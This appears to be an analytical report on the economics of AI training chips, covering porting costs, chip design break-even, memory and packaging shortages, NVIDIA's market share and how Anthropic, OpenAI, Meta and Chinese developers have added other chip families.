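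Sun and colleagues tried TorchTPU on one of their projects, a small GPT-2 model. Training took 1.98 hours, compared with 2.44 with PyTorch/XLA on the same TPU and 3.68 on the GPU. It cost $2.37, compared with $3.14 on the GPU. The agent wrote only 28 lines of working code and left the original files unchanged. Accuracy was 0.16 percentage points lower than on the GPU, within the normal variation between runs.

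Amazon is making the same change. AWS (2025) announced that Trainium would move from PyTorch/XLA to TorchNeuron, which also runs PyTorch in its usual way. In *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Chen and Patel (2026) report that SemiAnalysis's engineers tried Trainium3 for a couple of weeks. The engineers had a very good experience and preferred Amazon's tool for finding slow code to NVIDIA's and AMD's, but they ran into a couple of bugs and judged the software nowhere near as mature as CUDA.

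The trial gives an experienced team's impressions rather than a controlled measurement like Mince and colleagues', but it is useful because the team had worked with several companies' chips. Chen and Patel add that Trainium used to suit finished models better than research, since researchers keep changing their models and need a wider range of functions to work. They credit AI coding agents with some of Amazon's recent progress, so agents may make switching chips easier by improving the chip designers' own software as well as by helping with individual ports.

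### Porting costs and large purchases

The cost of porting matters much less to a company that buys many chips. Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $5 billion on chips, and moving to another chip family would cost $200 million in engineers' time and delays. If the other chips do the same work for 5% less, the laboratory saves $250 million, which is more than the move costs. A research group that spends $50,000 on computing would save $2,500, which might pay an engineer for a week.

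This difference may help explain why TPUs are common among frontier models but rare in research papers. Cheap agents could therefore change the habits of small users more than those of large laboratories. In Sun and colleagues' test of TorchTPU, each run on the TPU saved $0.77. At the study's median model fee of $9.74, a port would pay for itself after 13 runs if nobody had to spend much time checking it.

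Large laboratories also rely less on the public software that most of these tests measure. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic writes all of its own kernels for Trainium. Writing kernels takes rare skills, but a company that has them may be able to use a chip despite gaps in its PyTorch support.

Porting tests can estimate how much work a move takes and what may go wrong, but they can't explain why a laboratory commits billions of dollars to a chip. SemiAnalysis believes cloud companies win their largest AI customers mainly through scale, speed of delivery, close partnerships and price, and less through advanced software. A laboratory that has ported its code still needs a supplier that can deliver hundreds of thousands of chips on time.

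## Design costs, scarce components and market shares

In their 2018 Turing Award lecture, *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson predicted a "Cambrian explosion" of new chip architectures within a decade. General-purpose processors were improving more slowly, and Hennessy and Patterson argued that further gains would have to come from chips specialized for one kind of work, such as neural networks.

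The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counts about 150 companies developing more than 200 AI chips, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026). But most of these companies sell very little. Epoch AI estimates that five designers (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Researchers had most of the algorithms for deep neural networks decades before they had chips that could run them well. In the 1980s and 1990s, several groups built specialized machines for neural networks but had too few buyers to pay for continued development.

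GPUs, the first successful training chips, did not have this problem because sales to gamers had in effect already paid for their design. Hooker notes that a year after Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train its network to recognize cats, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

The hardware lottery also affects later chips. Hooker reports that new hardware is profitable only if it is used for more than three years, so designers concentrate on operations they expect developers to keep using, above all matrix multiplication. Ideas that need other operations then fall further behind. For example, capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

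The lottery does not explain why so few companies sell training chips, however, and Hooker described the range of hardware as becoming more varied.

### When a specialized chip pays

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) that a specialized chip is more likely to pay off when it is much faster than the general-purpose alternative, when that alternative improves slowly, and when the designer can sell enough chips to recover its costs.

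The rate at which general-purpose chips improve can matter as much as a specialized chip's initial advantage. If a specialized chip is twice as fast, general-purpose chips catch up in 1.7 years when they improve by 50% a year, but need more than seven years when they improve by 10%. The slowdown in ordinary processors therefore made specialized chips more attractive, as Hennessy and Patterson expected.

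A company that competes with NVIDIA has to match chips that are improving much faster than ordinary processors. Epoch AI estimates that the computing speed per dollar of AI chips has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop. If a competitor sets out to double the speed per dollar of today's best GPU, NVIDIA may therefore have caught up by the time the competitor's chip is ready.

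### The break-even rule

A company recovers the cost of designing a chip if:

number of chips > fixed cost ÷ saving per chip

A company that designs its own AI chip has fixed costs for design, testing and software, which stay about the same however many chips it makes. If it would otherwise buy GPUs, it saves the difference between the price of a GPU and the cost of making an equivalent chip. With fixed costs of $500 million and a saving of $10,000 per chip, for example, the company would need to make 50,000 chips to break even.

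The $500 million figure is only an illustration. Hooker gives a range of $30–80 million for a next-generation chip, but that figure dates from 2019, and a training chip also needs a software stack. Failed attempts add to the cost. If only one project in five succeeds, a company needs to expect about 250,000 chips from a successful project to justify the risk.

The $10,000 saving is close to what Google may get from its TPUs. The following calculation uses Epoch AI's estimates of chip prices and peak 8-bit speeds:

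- NVIDIA B200: $37,000 ÷ 2.53 H100-equivalents ≈ $14,600 per H100-equivalent
- Google TPU v7: $11,737 ÷ 2.33 H100-equivalents ≈ $5,000 per H100-equivalent

Google therefore saves about $9,600 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, it would recover $500 million after 52,000 H100-equivalents, or about 22,000 TPU v7s. Most of the saving comes from avoiding NVIDIA's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. Google also pays a margin to its design partner, Broadcom, but apparently a much smaller one.

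The calculation probably overstates Google's saving. The price of a TPU leaves out the salaries of Google's own chip designers and programmers, while NVIDIA's chip prices help pay for its software. Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of useful work.

NVIDIA can change the saving by changing its prices. The table shows how this affects the number of H100-equivalents Google would need, assuming the TPU's price stays the same.

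| Price of a B200 | Saving per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents needed to recover $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $18,500 (half) | $2,300 | 220,000 |
| $37,000 | $9,600 | 52,000 |
| $42,550 (15% higher) | $11,800 | 42,000 |

A large price cut by NVIDIA would make many in-house chips unprofitable, but the company has recently moved toward raising prices. Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in* reports that some of NVIDIA's biggest customers have been told to expect server prices to rise, in many cases by more than 15%.

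### Who can reach the necessary volume

A chip design that costs $500 million adds $50,000 to the cost of each chip if a company makes 10,000, but only $125 if it makes four million. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold four million H100s and H200s outside China, for about $100 billion. That is about $25,000 per chip, so a design cost of $125 would be 0.5% of the price.

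Google and Amazon can reach high chip volumes because they are their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google had received about 2.3 million TPU v6e chips by early November 2025, and Amazon about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. Few other companies need so many chips. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

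Being a large buyer does not ensure that a company will produce its own chips in large numbers. Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, but Epoch AI says they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. Google has had longer to develop its chips and software.

A lower price alone does not win customers. Epoch AI's table lists AMD's MI300X at $12,500 and NVIDIA's H100 at $25,000. SemiAnalysis measured the MI300X as about 14% slower than the H100 in late 2024, but at those prices it would still do the same work for 42% less. AMD nevertheless shipped only about 325,000 MI300Xs in 2024, compared with NVIDIA's 2.7 million H100s and H200s. The prices are approximate, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many buyers were willing to pay more for NVIDIA's software, reliability or supply.

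Design costs also matter less as the market grows. NVIDIA shipped about a million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, so 50,000 chips would be 5% of that quarter's shipments. Many more companies could now recover $500 million than in 2017, and some of NVIDIA's customers are pursuing their own chips. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom, and Mint reports that Anthropic is planning its own. The need to recover design costs explains why small companies struggled to enter the market, but not why only five designers remain large in a market of this size.

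### Chip projects that ended or changed hands

Intel bought the startup Nervana in 2016 to compete in AI chips. In December 2019 it bought a second startup, Habana Labs, for about $2 billion, and within two months it stopped developing Nervana's training chip. Intel said it had listened to customers and preferred Habana's design because one architecture could both train and run models. Keeping both would have meant paying for two designs and two software stacks. Intel's AI accelerators have still had limited success, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网).

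Graphcore raised about $700 million for its processors. At a profit of $10,000 per chip, it would have needed to sell 70,000 chips to earn that back. Its revenue in 2022 was only $2.7 million, the price of 90 NVIDIA GPUs at $30,000 each. Graphcore warned in its accounts that it needed more funding to keep operating, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank bought it in July 2024. Besides selling too few chips, Graphcore had a performance problem, as its chip did badly in Google's comparison with the TPU v4.

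Tesla designed its own chips for Dojo, a computer for training self-driving software. Elon Musk, its chief executive, shut the project down in August 2025, saying it made no sense to divide Tesla's resources between two very different chip designs. The other design also goes into Tesla's cars and robots, so Tesla can spread the design cost over many more chips. Of the four cases, this one most clearly supports the break-even argument. The shutdown may not be permanent, since Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would resume work on a third generation of Dojo.

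In December 2025, NVIDIA licensed technology from the chip startup Groq and hired its founder and other senior staff, while Groq remained formally independent. The Daily Upside's *In AI Chip Race, Nvidia's Biggest Customers Become Competitors* values the deal at $17 billion, although early press reports gave $20 billion. At either price, Groq was hardly a commercial failure. It had designed its chip to run trained models quickly, so the deal removed a possible competitor in that market rather than an established supplier of training chips.

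Cerebras shows that a startup with an unusual chip design can survive on its own. It raised $5.5 billion in its initial public offering in May 2026, and its shares rose 68% on the first day of trading. Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI both use its chips. But The Daily Upside describes the chips as focused on inference (running finished models), so the company's success is weak evidence of demand for them in frontier training.

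The examples of five well-known companies can't establish how often chip projects fail or which cause matters most. But Intel and Tesla each dropped one project in favor of another design within the company, after deciding to stop paying for two.

### Packaging and memory

A designer with enough money and customers still needs factories to make its chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used:

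- over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity
- over 90% of its HBM, measured by value
- about 12% of its most advanced processor silicon, called logic dies

Phones, PCs and networking equipment also use advanced logic dies, so an AI company that needs more of them can outbid a phone maker for existing capacity. But manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI chips, so the industry as a whole can get more of them only when suppliers expand.

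The shortage shifted from CoWoS to HBM during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four designers took nearly all CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, but their share fell to 80–85% as TSMC expanded production. In the second half of 2025, they took nearly all the HBM. The later CoWoS share is somewhat below the annual estimate of over 90%, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) rounds to "around 90%".

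All these percentages are based on indirect evidence. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI used outside estimates of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. It calculated demand from estimated chip sales and the parts in each chip, allowing about eight weeks between packaging and shipment and 16 weeks for logic dies. Errors in the sales figures carry over into the component shares.

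Scarce components probably make it harder for a small designer to grow than to get started. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) costs about $10–20 per gigabyte. At $15, the memory for 50,000 chips with 192 GB each costs $144 million, or about 0.5% of the $31.6 billion of HBM that Epoch AI estimates was available for chips shipped in 2025. Memory for a million chips would cost $2.9 billion, or 9% of the supply. A newcomer might be able to buy enough HBM for 50,000 chips, but a million chips would need nearly all the HBM that the four largest designers left over.

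Large designers can also pay suppliers to expand. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are essentially sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the machines for them. NVIDIA's share of the world's HBM rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025, partly because its newer chips contain more memory. A B300 has 288 GB, twice as much as an H200.

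Memory has become the main cost of making an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the four designers' spending on components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. This gives designers a reason to avoid high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Cerebras and Groq keep fast memory on the processor, and Majestic Labs, another startup, plans to use cheaper ordinary memory. These companies avoid competing with NVIDIA for HBM, but all three are concentrating on inference rather than training.

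TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing, so how it divides its capacity affects almost every designer's plans. 虎嗅网 reports that NVIDIA has used its long relationship with TSMC to secure advanced capacity. A new designer has to reserve capacity well before it knows how many chips it can sell. Logic dies may become scarcer too, as NVIDIA's Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

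### Why NVIDIA's share ranges from half to 92%

By late 2025, NVIDIA had sold about half of all AI chips and accounted for about two-thirds of their computing power, according to Epoch AI. Using different measures, The Indian Express reported that NVIDIA controlled 92% of the market, and in August 2026 虎嗅网 put its share at about 90%.

The table gives each designer's share of shipments in the third quarter of 2025, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips. Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

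| Designer | Chips | Computing power | Spending on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 38% | 61% | 77% |
| Google | 29% | 20% | 7% |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| AMD | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Huawei | 7% | 3% | 7% |

NVIDIA's share of computing power is higher than its share of chips because its chips are faster on average. A B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, while a Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of one. NVIDIA's share of spending is higher still because it charges more for the same computing power. Epoch AI values each TPU at what Google pays Broadcom rather than what Google could charge for it.

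The 92% figure probably leaves out most in-house chips. Without Google and Amazon, NVIDIA's share of spending in the table rises from 77% to 87%, and without Huawei as well, it rises to 95%. The Indian Express does not explain how its figure was calculated, but a measure of sales to outside customers would fall in this range. Such a measure is useful for investors, but it excludes the TPUs on which Google trains its Gemini models.

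How much computing power a chip provides depends on the task. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares chips by peak speed and by an index of how well they run AI agents. The index takes memory and the links between chips into account. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, made up 50% of all peak computing power sold by mid-2026 but 73% of the inference capacity estimated with this index. The estimate ignores differences in software, and in a test with one large AI model, NVIDIA's GB300 reached only about half its predicted speed.

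None of these measures isolates training. Companies use most of the same chips for inference, experiments and final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent less than 30% of their research computing budgets on final runs. A designer's share of shipments could therefore differ greatly from its share of frontier training.

### The missing TPUs of 2022

Epoch AI's sales data cover only NVIDIA in early 2022, so a chart of them shows NVIDIA with 100% of AI computing power at that time. The data for Google begin in the last quarter of 2022, and those for Amazon, AMD and Huawei in 2024. Google was using TPUs before its data begin, for example to train PaLM, which it published in April 2022.

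The same problem produces a false drop in NVIDIA's share in early 2024. NVIDIA had 84% of the computing power in the data in the last quarter of 2023 and 62% in the next quarter. Nearly all of that drop comes from adding three designers to the data that had already been selling chips. If only NVIDIA and Google are counted in both quarters, NVIDIA's share falls just two points, to 82%.

With all five designers included, NVIDIA's share stayed between 61% and 65% in every quarter from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates for April–June 2026 as 62.5% for NVIDIA and 25.4% for Google. Google's share has roughly doubled since early 2024, apparently at the expense of the smaller designers rather than NVIDIA.

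### The effective number of chip families

A simple count of chip families gives a family with 1% of the market the same weight as one with 60%. The effective number corrects for this:

effective number = 1 ÷ the sum of the squared shares

If five chip families each have 20% of the market, the effective number of families is five. If one has 96% and the others have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.1. Each of the five designers has one main family of training chips, so a designer's market share can stand in for its family's share.

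For April–June 2026, the squared shares of NVIDIA and Google add up to 0.625² + 0.254² ≈ 0.455. Hindustan Times does not break down the other 12.1%, so the effective number of designers is between 2.13, if one designer held all of the remainder, and 2.20, if many tiny designers shared it.

| Quarter | NVIDIA | Google | Others | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 62% | 13% | 25% | 2.4 |
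| July–September 2025 | 61% | 20% | 19% | 2.3 |
| April–June 2026 | 62.5% | 25.4% | 12.1% | 2.1–2.2 |

The small decline may not be real. The 2026 estimate comes from a later version of Epoch AI's data, and Epoch AI is least certain about Amazon. The effective number for the third quarter of 2025 would be 2.6 if Amazon shipped twice as many chips as Epoch AI estimates, and 2.1 if it shipped half as many. Still, the figures rule out a large shift toward an even market. TPUs have gained market share, but computing power remains about as concentrated as if two equal families shared it.

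The worldwide figure also combines markets with different suppliers. The research firm IDC estimates that NVIDIA supplied 55% of the cards shipped in China in 2025, AMD 4% and Chinese companies 41%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei led the Chinese companies with about 812,000 of the roughly four million cards. These shares give an effective number of suppliers of about 2.8 by units, compared with 3.5 for the world in the third quarter of 2025. Chinese buyers had more domestic suppliers, but few of the TPUs and Trainium chips that raise the world figure.

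The same formula, applied to computing power in the third quarter of 2025, gives an effective number of 4.6 for chip designs and 2.3 for families. For manufacturers it gives only 1.1, if TSMC made all the chips except Huawei's.

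## Developers that changed chips, by choice or under export controls

The circumstances in which a developer changes chips can show what had kept it on the old ones. If software was the main obstacle, the developers with the strongest engineering teams should have moved first. If supply mattered more, developers should have moved when another company could supply enough chips and NVIDIA couldn't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have added other companies' chips by choice, while Chinese developers have done so under pressure from US export controls and their own government.

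### Anthropic's four chip families

Anthropic has changed chips more extensively than the other two US developers. It trained its earlier Claude models on Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, according to Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment*. By March 2025 it had agreed to train the next version at Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon planned to equip with hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips. In April 2026, Anthropic reported using over a million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude.

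Anthropic also kept the older chips. It describes training and running Claude on all three families and matching each job to the chips that suit it best (Anthropic, 2026). By July 2026 it was also using AMD's MI355X GPUs, although AMD does not say what for.

A million Trainium2s have about the same peak speed as 670,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a likely range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Those million chips would be a little over half of that. Anthropic's total had probably grown by April, which would make the share lower, but Trainium had clearly become one of its main chips.

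Anthropic's move to Amazon's Trainium chips took years. Soon after Anthropic was founded in 2021, Amazon lent it a first-generation Trainium chip for a weekend. During that weekend, an Anthropic employee found a flaw in the compiler, the software that turns a model's code into instructions for the chip. Anthropic agreed to train Claude at Rainier about three years later. Some of that time went into developing a better chip, so the porting itself took less time than the delay suggests.

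### What Anthropic has ordered

Most of the chips in Anthropic's agreements have yet to arrive. Its April 2026 agreement with Amazon is for up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, and it expected nearly 1 GW of that by the end of the year. Developers now state their largest orders in gigawatts of electrical power, so it is hard to tell how many chips they include. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's technology over ten years. That sum covers Trainium2 through Trainium4 and, according to Amazon, tens of millions of cores of its Graviton CPUs.

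The same month, Anthropic ordered "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs from Google and Broadcom, to come online from 2027. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* puts the amount at 3.5 GW, citing CNBC. heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* calculates that this would power 3.5 million TPU v7s at 1,000 watts each. The number would be lower, since servers and cooling also need power and later TPUs will probably use more. But even half as many would have the computing power of about 4 million H100s, roughly the same as all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025.

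heise online also describes the new TPUs as chips for running finished models. Anthropic's announcement sets no such limit, and it lists TPUs among the chips on which Anthropic trains Claude.

Anthropic's contracts differ in how firmly they bind it. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives these figures from a confidential prospectus of September 2026:

| Partner | Planned spending | Terms |
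|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases, largely non-cancelable |
| Google | $111.1 billion | Payable regardless of use |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Payable regardless of use |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely cancelable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Non-cancelable except for a serious breach |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | Not stated |

Anthropic's agreements with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total. Its xAI agreements are for NVIDIA chips, so if it had to cut spending, it could most easily give up some of its NVIDIA capacity. It would still have to pay for other NVIDIA chips, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent those out too.

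Some of these amounts have since changed. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* cites the later public filing for a total commitment of $542–567 billion, including up to $120.5 billion for NVIDIA capacity from SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Anthropic is therefore buying more from every family, including NVIDIA's. It told investors that a shortage of computing power would be the main limit on AI, which suggests it added suppliers largely because no single one could deliver enough.

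Anthropic also plans to make its own chip. In August 2026 it confirmed that it was hiring a design team but gave no timeline, according to NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers*. The stated aim is to make Claude run faster and more efficiently at the scale customers need, which sounds more like inference than training, but Anthropic has not ruled out either.

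### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to install 6 GW of AMD's GPUs over several generations, starting with 1 GW of the MI450 series in the second half of 2026. AMD (2025) also describes earlier joint work on the MI300X and MI350X. Six gigawatts is more than three times the 1.9 GW that OpenAI reported for all its computing at the end of 2025.

Meta signed an agreement with AMD of up to the same size in February 2026. It begins with a version of the MI450 customized for Meta's work. In AMD's announcement (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describes the purchase as "efficient inference compute". Meta had already installed many of AMD's MI300 and MI350 chips.

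The new chips come in Helios, a rack of 72 linked GPUs. In July 2026, Meta was still testing its software on Helios, according to IT-Online's *AMD launches full-stack compute for agentic AI* (2026). By early November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all running models on the first racks, according to Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD’s Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026), which cites AMD's results. None of the three had completed its planned installation.

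OpenAI also designed its own chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. It introduced the chip for inference in June 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) confirms that OpenAI did not design it for training. OpenAI expected to install a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips.

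The table shows how much of each agreement was in place by November 2026.

| Developer and chip | In use | Promised | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Trainium | Over a million Trainium2s | Up to 5 GW | Training and inference |
| Anthropic, TPU | Number not disclosed | About 3.5 GW from 2027 | Training and inference |
| Anthropic, AMD | MI355Xs and first Helios racks | Up to 2 GW from the first half of 2027 | Training and inference planned |
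| OpenAI, AMD | First Helios racks | 6 GW | Inference; training not confirmed |
| OpenAI, Jalapeño | Few or none | Several generations, at gigawatt scale | Inference |
| Meta, AMD | MI300s, MI350s and first Helios racks | Up to 6 GW | Mainly inference |

Among alternatives to NVIDIA's chips, only Trainium and TPUs are confirmed to have helped train these companies' leading models. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.3-Codex on NVIDIA's GB200, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on NVIDIA's H100s. Ríos and colleagues also link Meta's open models to Google's and AMD's chips, but such a link does not show how large a run was or whether it produced a leading model.

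### DeepSeek and Huawei's Ascend chips

DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers of open models, trained its V3 model only on NVIDIA chips. According to a 2025 Tom's Hardware article cited by Ríos and colleagues, Chinese authorities had urged DeepSeek to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. After several failures, DeepSeek reportedly went back to NVIDIA chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference.

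DeepSeek has not published an account of these runs, so outsiders can't tell whether the chips, the links between them or the software caused the failures. The remedy would depend on the cause, since engineers at Huawei and DeepSeek could fix software within months, while unreliable chips might require a new design.

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Press reports say it trained the model on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips and adapted it to run well on Huawei's. But TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) says DeepSeek has so far used Ascend chips mainly to run its models rather than train them. Both accounts can be true if DeepSeek did most of V4's training on NVIDIA chips and only a small part on Ascend.

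In June 2026, a Huawei-led team reported that it had post-trained DeepSeek's largest V4 model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training is further training after the long main run. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the account to the Shenzhen government and notes that the team adjusted all of the model's parameters. The team started with a finished model, so its work doesn't show which chips DeepSeek itself had used.

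It was still a demanding test. Training Llama 3.1 405B fills the memory of 102 H100s, and at the same rate a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would fill about 400. The model therefore had to be split among hundreds of Ascend chips, which had to exchange data correctly. A main training run would need many more chips and last far longer. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but are struggling with training.

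Unnamed industry sources say DeepSeek now plans to use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 as the main training chip for V5. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects the training to take place in 2027. A completed run would be much stronger evidence than the post-training test.

### Zhipu, Baidu and the evidence for other Chinese models

The evidence for Chinese training hardware ranges from developers' own documents to plans that only the press has reported.

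| Model or run | Training chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Ascend and NVIDIA | Epoch AI's database |
| DeepSeek V3 | NVIDIA | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek R2, 2025 attempt | Ascend, then NVIDIA | Press report |
| DeepSeek V4 | NVIDIA and Ascend | Press reports |
| Post-training of V4 by a Huawei-led team | Ascend 910C | Shenzhen government |
| At least one Zhipu model | Ascend | Disclosed |
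| DeepSeek V5 | Ascend 950, planned | Press reports |

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, provides the best evidence that a Chinese laboratory can train on Ascend chips, because its own documents describe the training. But those documents don't show that Zhipu trained its largest models this way. Published accounts also skew toward successes, since developers have little reason to describe failed runs.

Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan shows that a large Chinese company could use Ascend chips for part of a training run by late 2021. Baidu published it almost a year before the United States restricted sales of NVIDIA's most advanced AI chips to China, so it is a poor example of a switch under export controls. Training without NVIDIA chips has been the harder step since then.

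Chinese developers have other domestic options. Reports link Alibaba to both NVIDIA's chips and those of its chip unit, T-Head. Like DeepSeek, Alibaba appears to have added domestic chips while keeping NVIDIA's.

### Huawei's place in China

Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as the main source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The change followed a pause in NVIDIA's official exports to China after the United States tightened its controls on the H20.

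This differs from IDC's 2025 figures, which give NVIDIA 55% and Huawei about 20%, because IDC counts cards shipped while Epoch AI adds up rated arithmetic speed. NVIDIA had reduced the H20's arithmetic speed to comply with US rules, so a large number of H20s adds relatively little to Epoch AI's total. Rated speed probably overstates Huawei's position, since it doesn't measure how well the chips work together in a long training run.

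Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out smuggled NVIDIA chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites Grunewald and Fist's estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Such chips may be disproportionately important for training because they run the software Chinese developers already have.

Chinese companies also have little computing power compared with the large US companies. Epoch AI estimates that they owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about 25%, so the Chinese total was a little over 1 million. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. Even if every Chinese developer switched to Huawei, the worldwide shares of chip families would hardly change.

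### What switching cost, and who paid

Anthropic's main cost of using four chip families was probably engineers' time. It writes its own kernels for Trainium and built software that distributes work among the four families. If 200 engineers did this work at $500,000 a year each, they would cost $100 million a year, about 0.6% of what Anthropic was spending on computing in the first half of 2026.

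AI agents may now be reducing that work. At AMD's event in July 2026, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said Claude had set up AMD's servers by itself over a weekend, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*. Brown was speaking as AMD's guest, a day after the two companies announced their agreement. Setting up servers is also much easier than completing a frontier training run on them. AMD and Anthropic also plan to use Claude to improve AMD's ROCm software, which would help AMD's other customers too.

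OpenAI advertised a nine-month design period for Jalapeño, measured from the initial design until the design was ready for manufacturing (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *OpenAI launches first in-house AI chip in partnership with Broadcom*). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the start of the work to mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. The first systems will therefore have taken about two and a half years to reach data centers, even though Jalapeño does not have to train models.

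Chip suppliers have paid part of the cost of switching. AMD gave OpenAI and Meta each warrants, which are rights to buy its stock, for up to 160 million shares. The warrants take effect in stages as the two companies buy more chips and AMD's share price rises. If OpenAI gained $200 on each share, it would make $32 billion, or about $5.3 billion for each of the six gigawatts of chips in its deal. That would in effect be a large discount, paid for by AMD's other shareholders.

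AMD has also promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and put $1 billion into Meta. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026, when it added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more. An investment is less generous than a warrant because the supplier gets shares for its money, but it still helps the customer pay for chips. Amazon's investment may not have determined Anthropic's choice of chip, since two people familiar with Anthropic's agreement told Semafor that the decision to use Trainium was separate. Like its competitors, NVIDIA invests in AI developers.

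DeepSeek had to bear more of the risk of changing chips than Anthropic did. Anthropic could test Trainium while it kept training on TPUs and GPUs, so a failed test would have set it back little. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a major model on chips that had never completed such a run for it, and lost the time and computing power it used on the failed attempts. Switching under pressure therefore seems to have caused greater losses than switching by choice, but the comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek was also moving to a weaker chip.

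None of the announcements compares the same frontier model trained on two chip families, so the cost in performance remains unknown for both groups.

### Whether reliance on a few families is ending

NVIDIA's share of computing power was 62.5% in the second quarter of 2026, about the same as in early 2024, which suggests that concentration was not yet ending. The large AMD deliveries had not begun by then, so the market figures don't yet reflect them. Their effect should be visible by the end of 2027 if AMD delivers what it has promised.

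The agreements are more consistent with training spreading from one or two chip families to three or four. Epoch AI estimates that five US developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train on chips other than NVIDIA's, accounted for 45% of that. But Google has trained on TPUs since 2017, and Anthropic used them before it adopted Trainium. The clearest recent change among the five is therefore that Anthropic added a third family for training.

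A company that uses four families of chips may still depend on a single family for each training run. Anthropic, for example, can train one model on Trainium and another on TPUs. Using several families protects it if one supplier fails to deliver, but a fault in the middle of a run could still force it to wait or start again.

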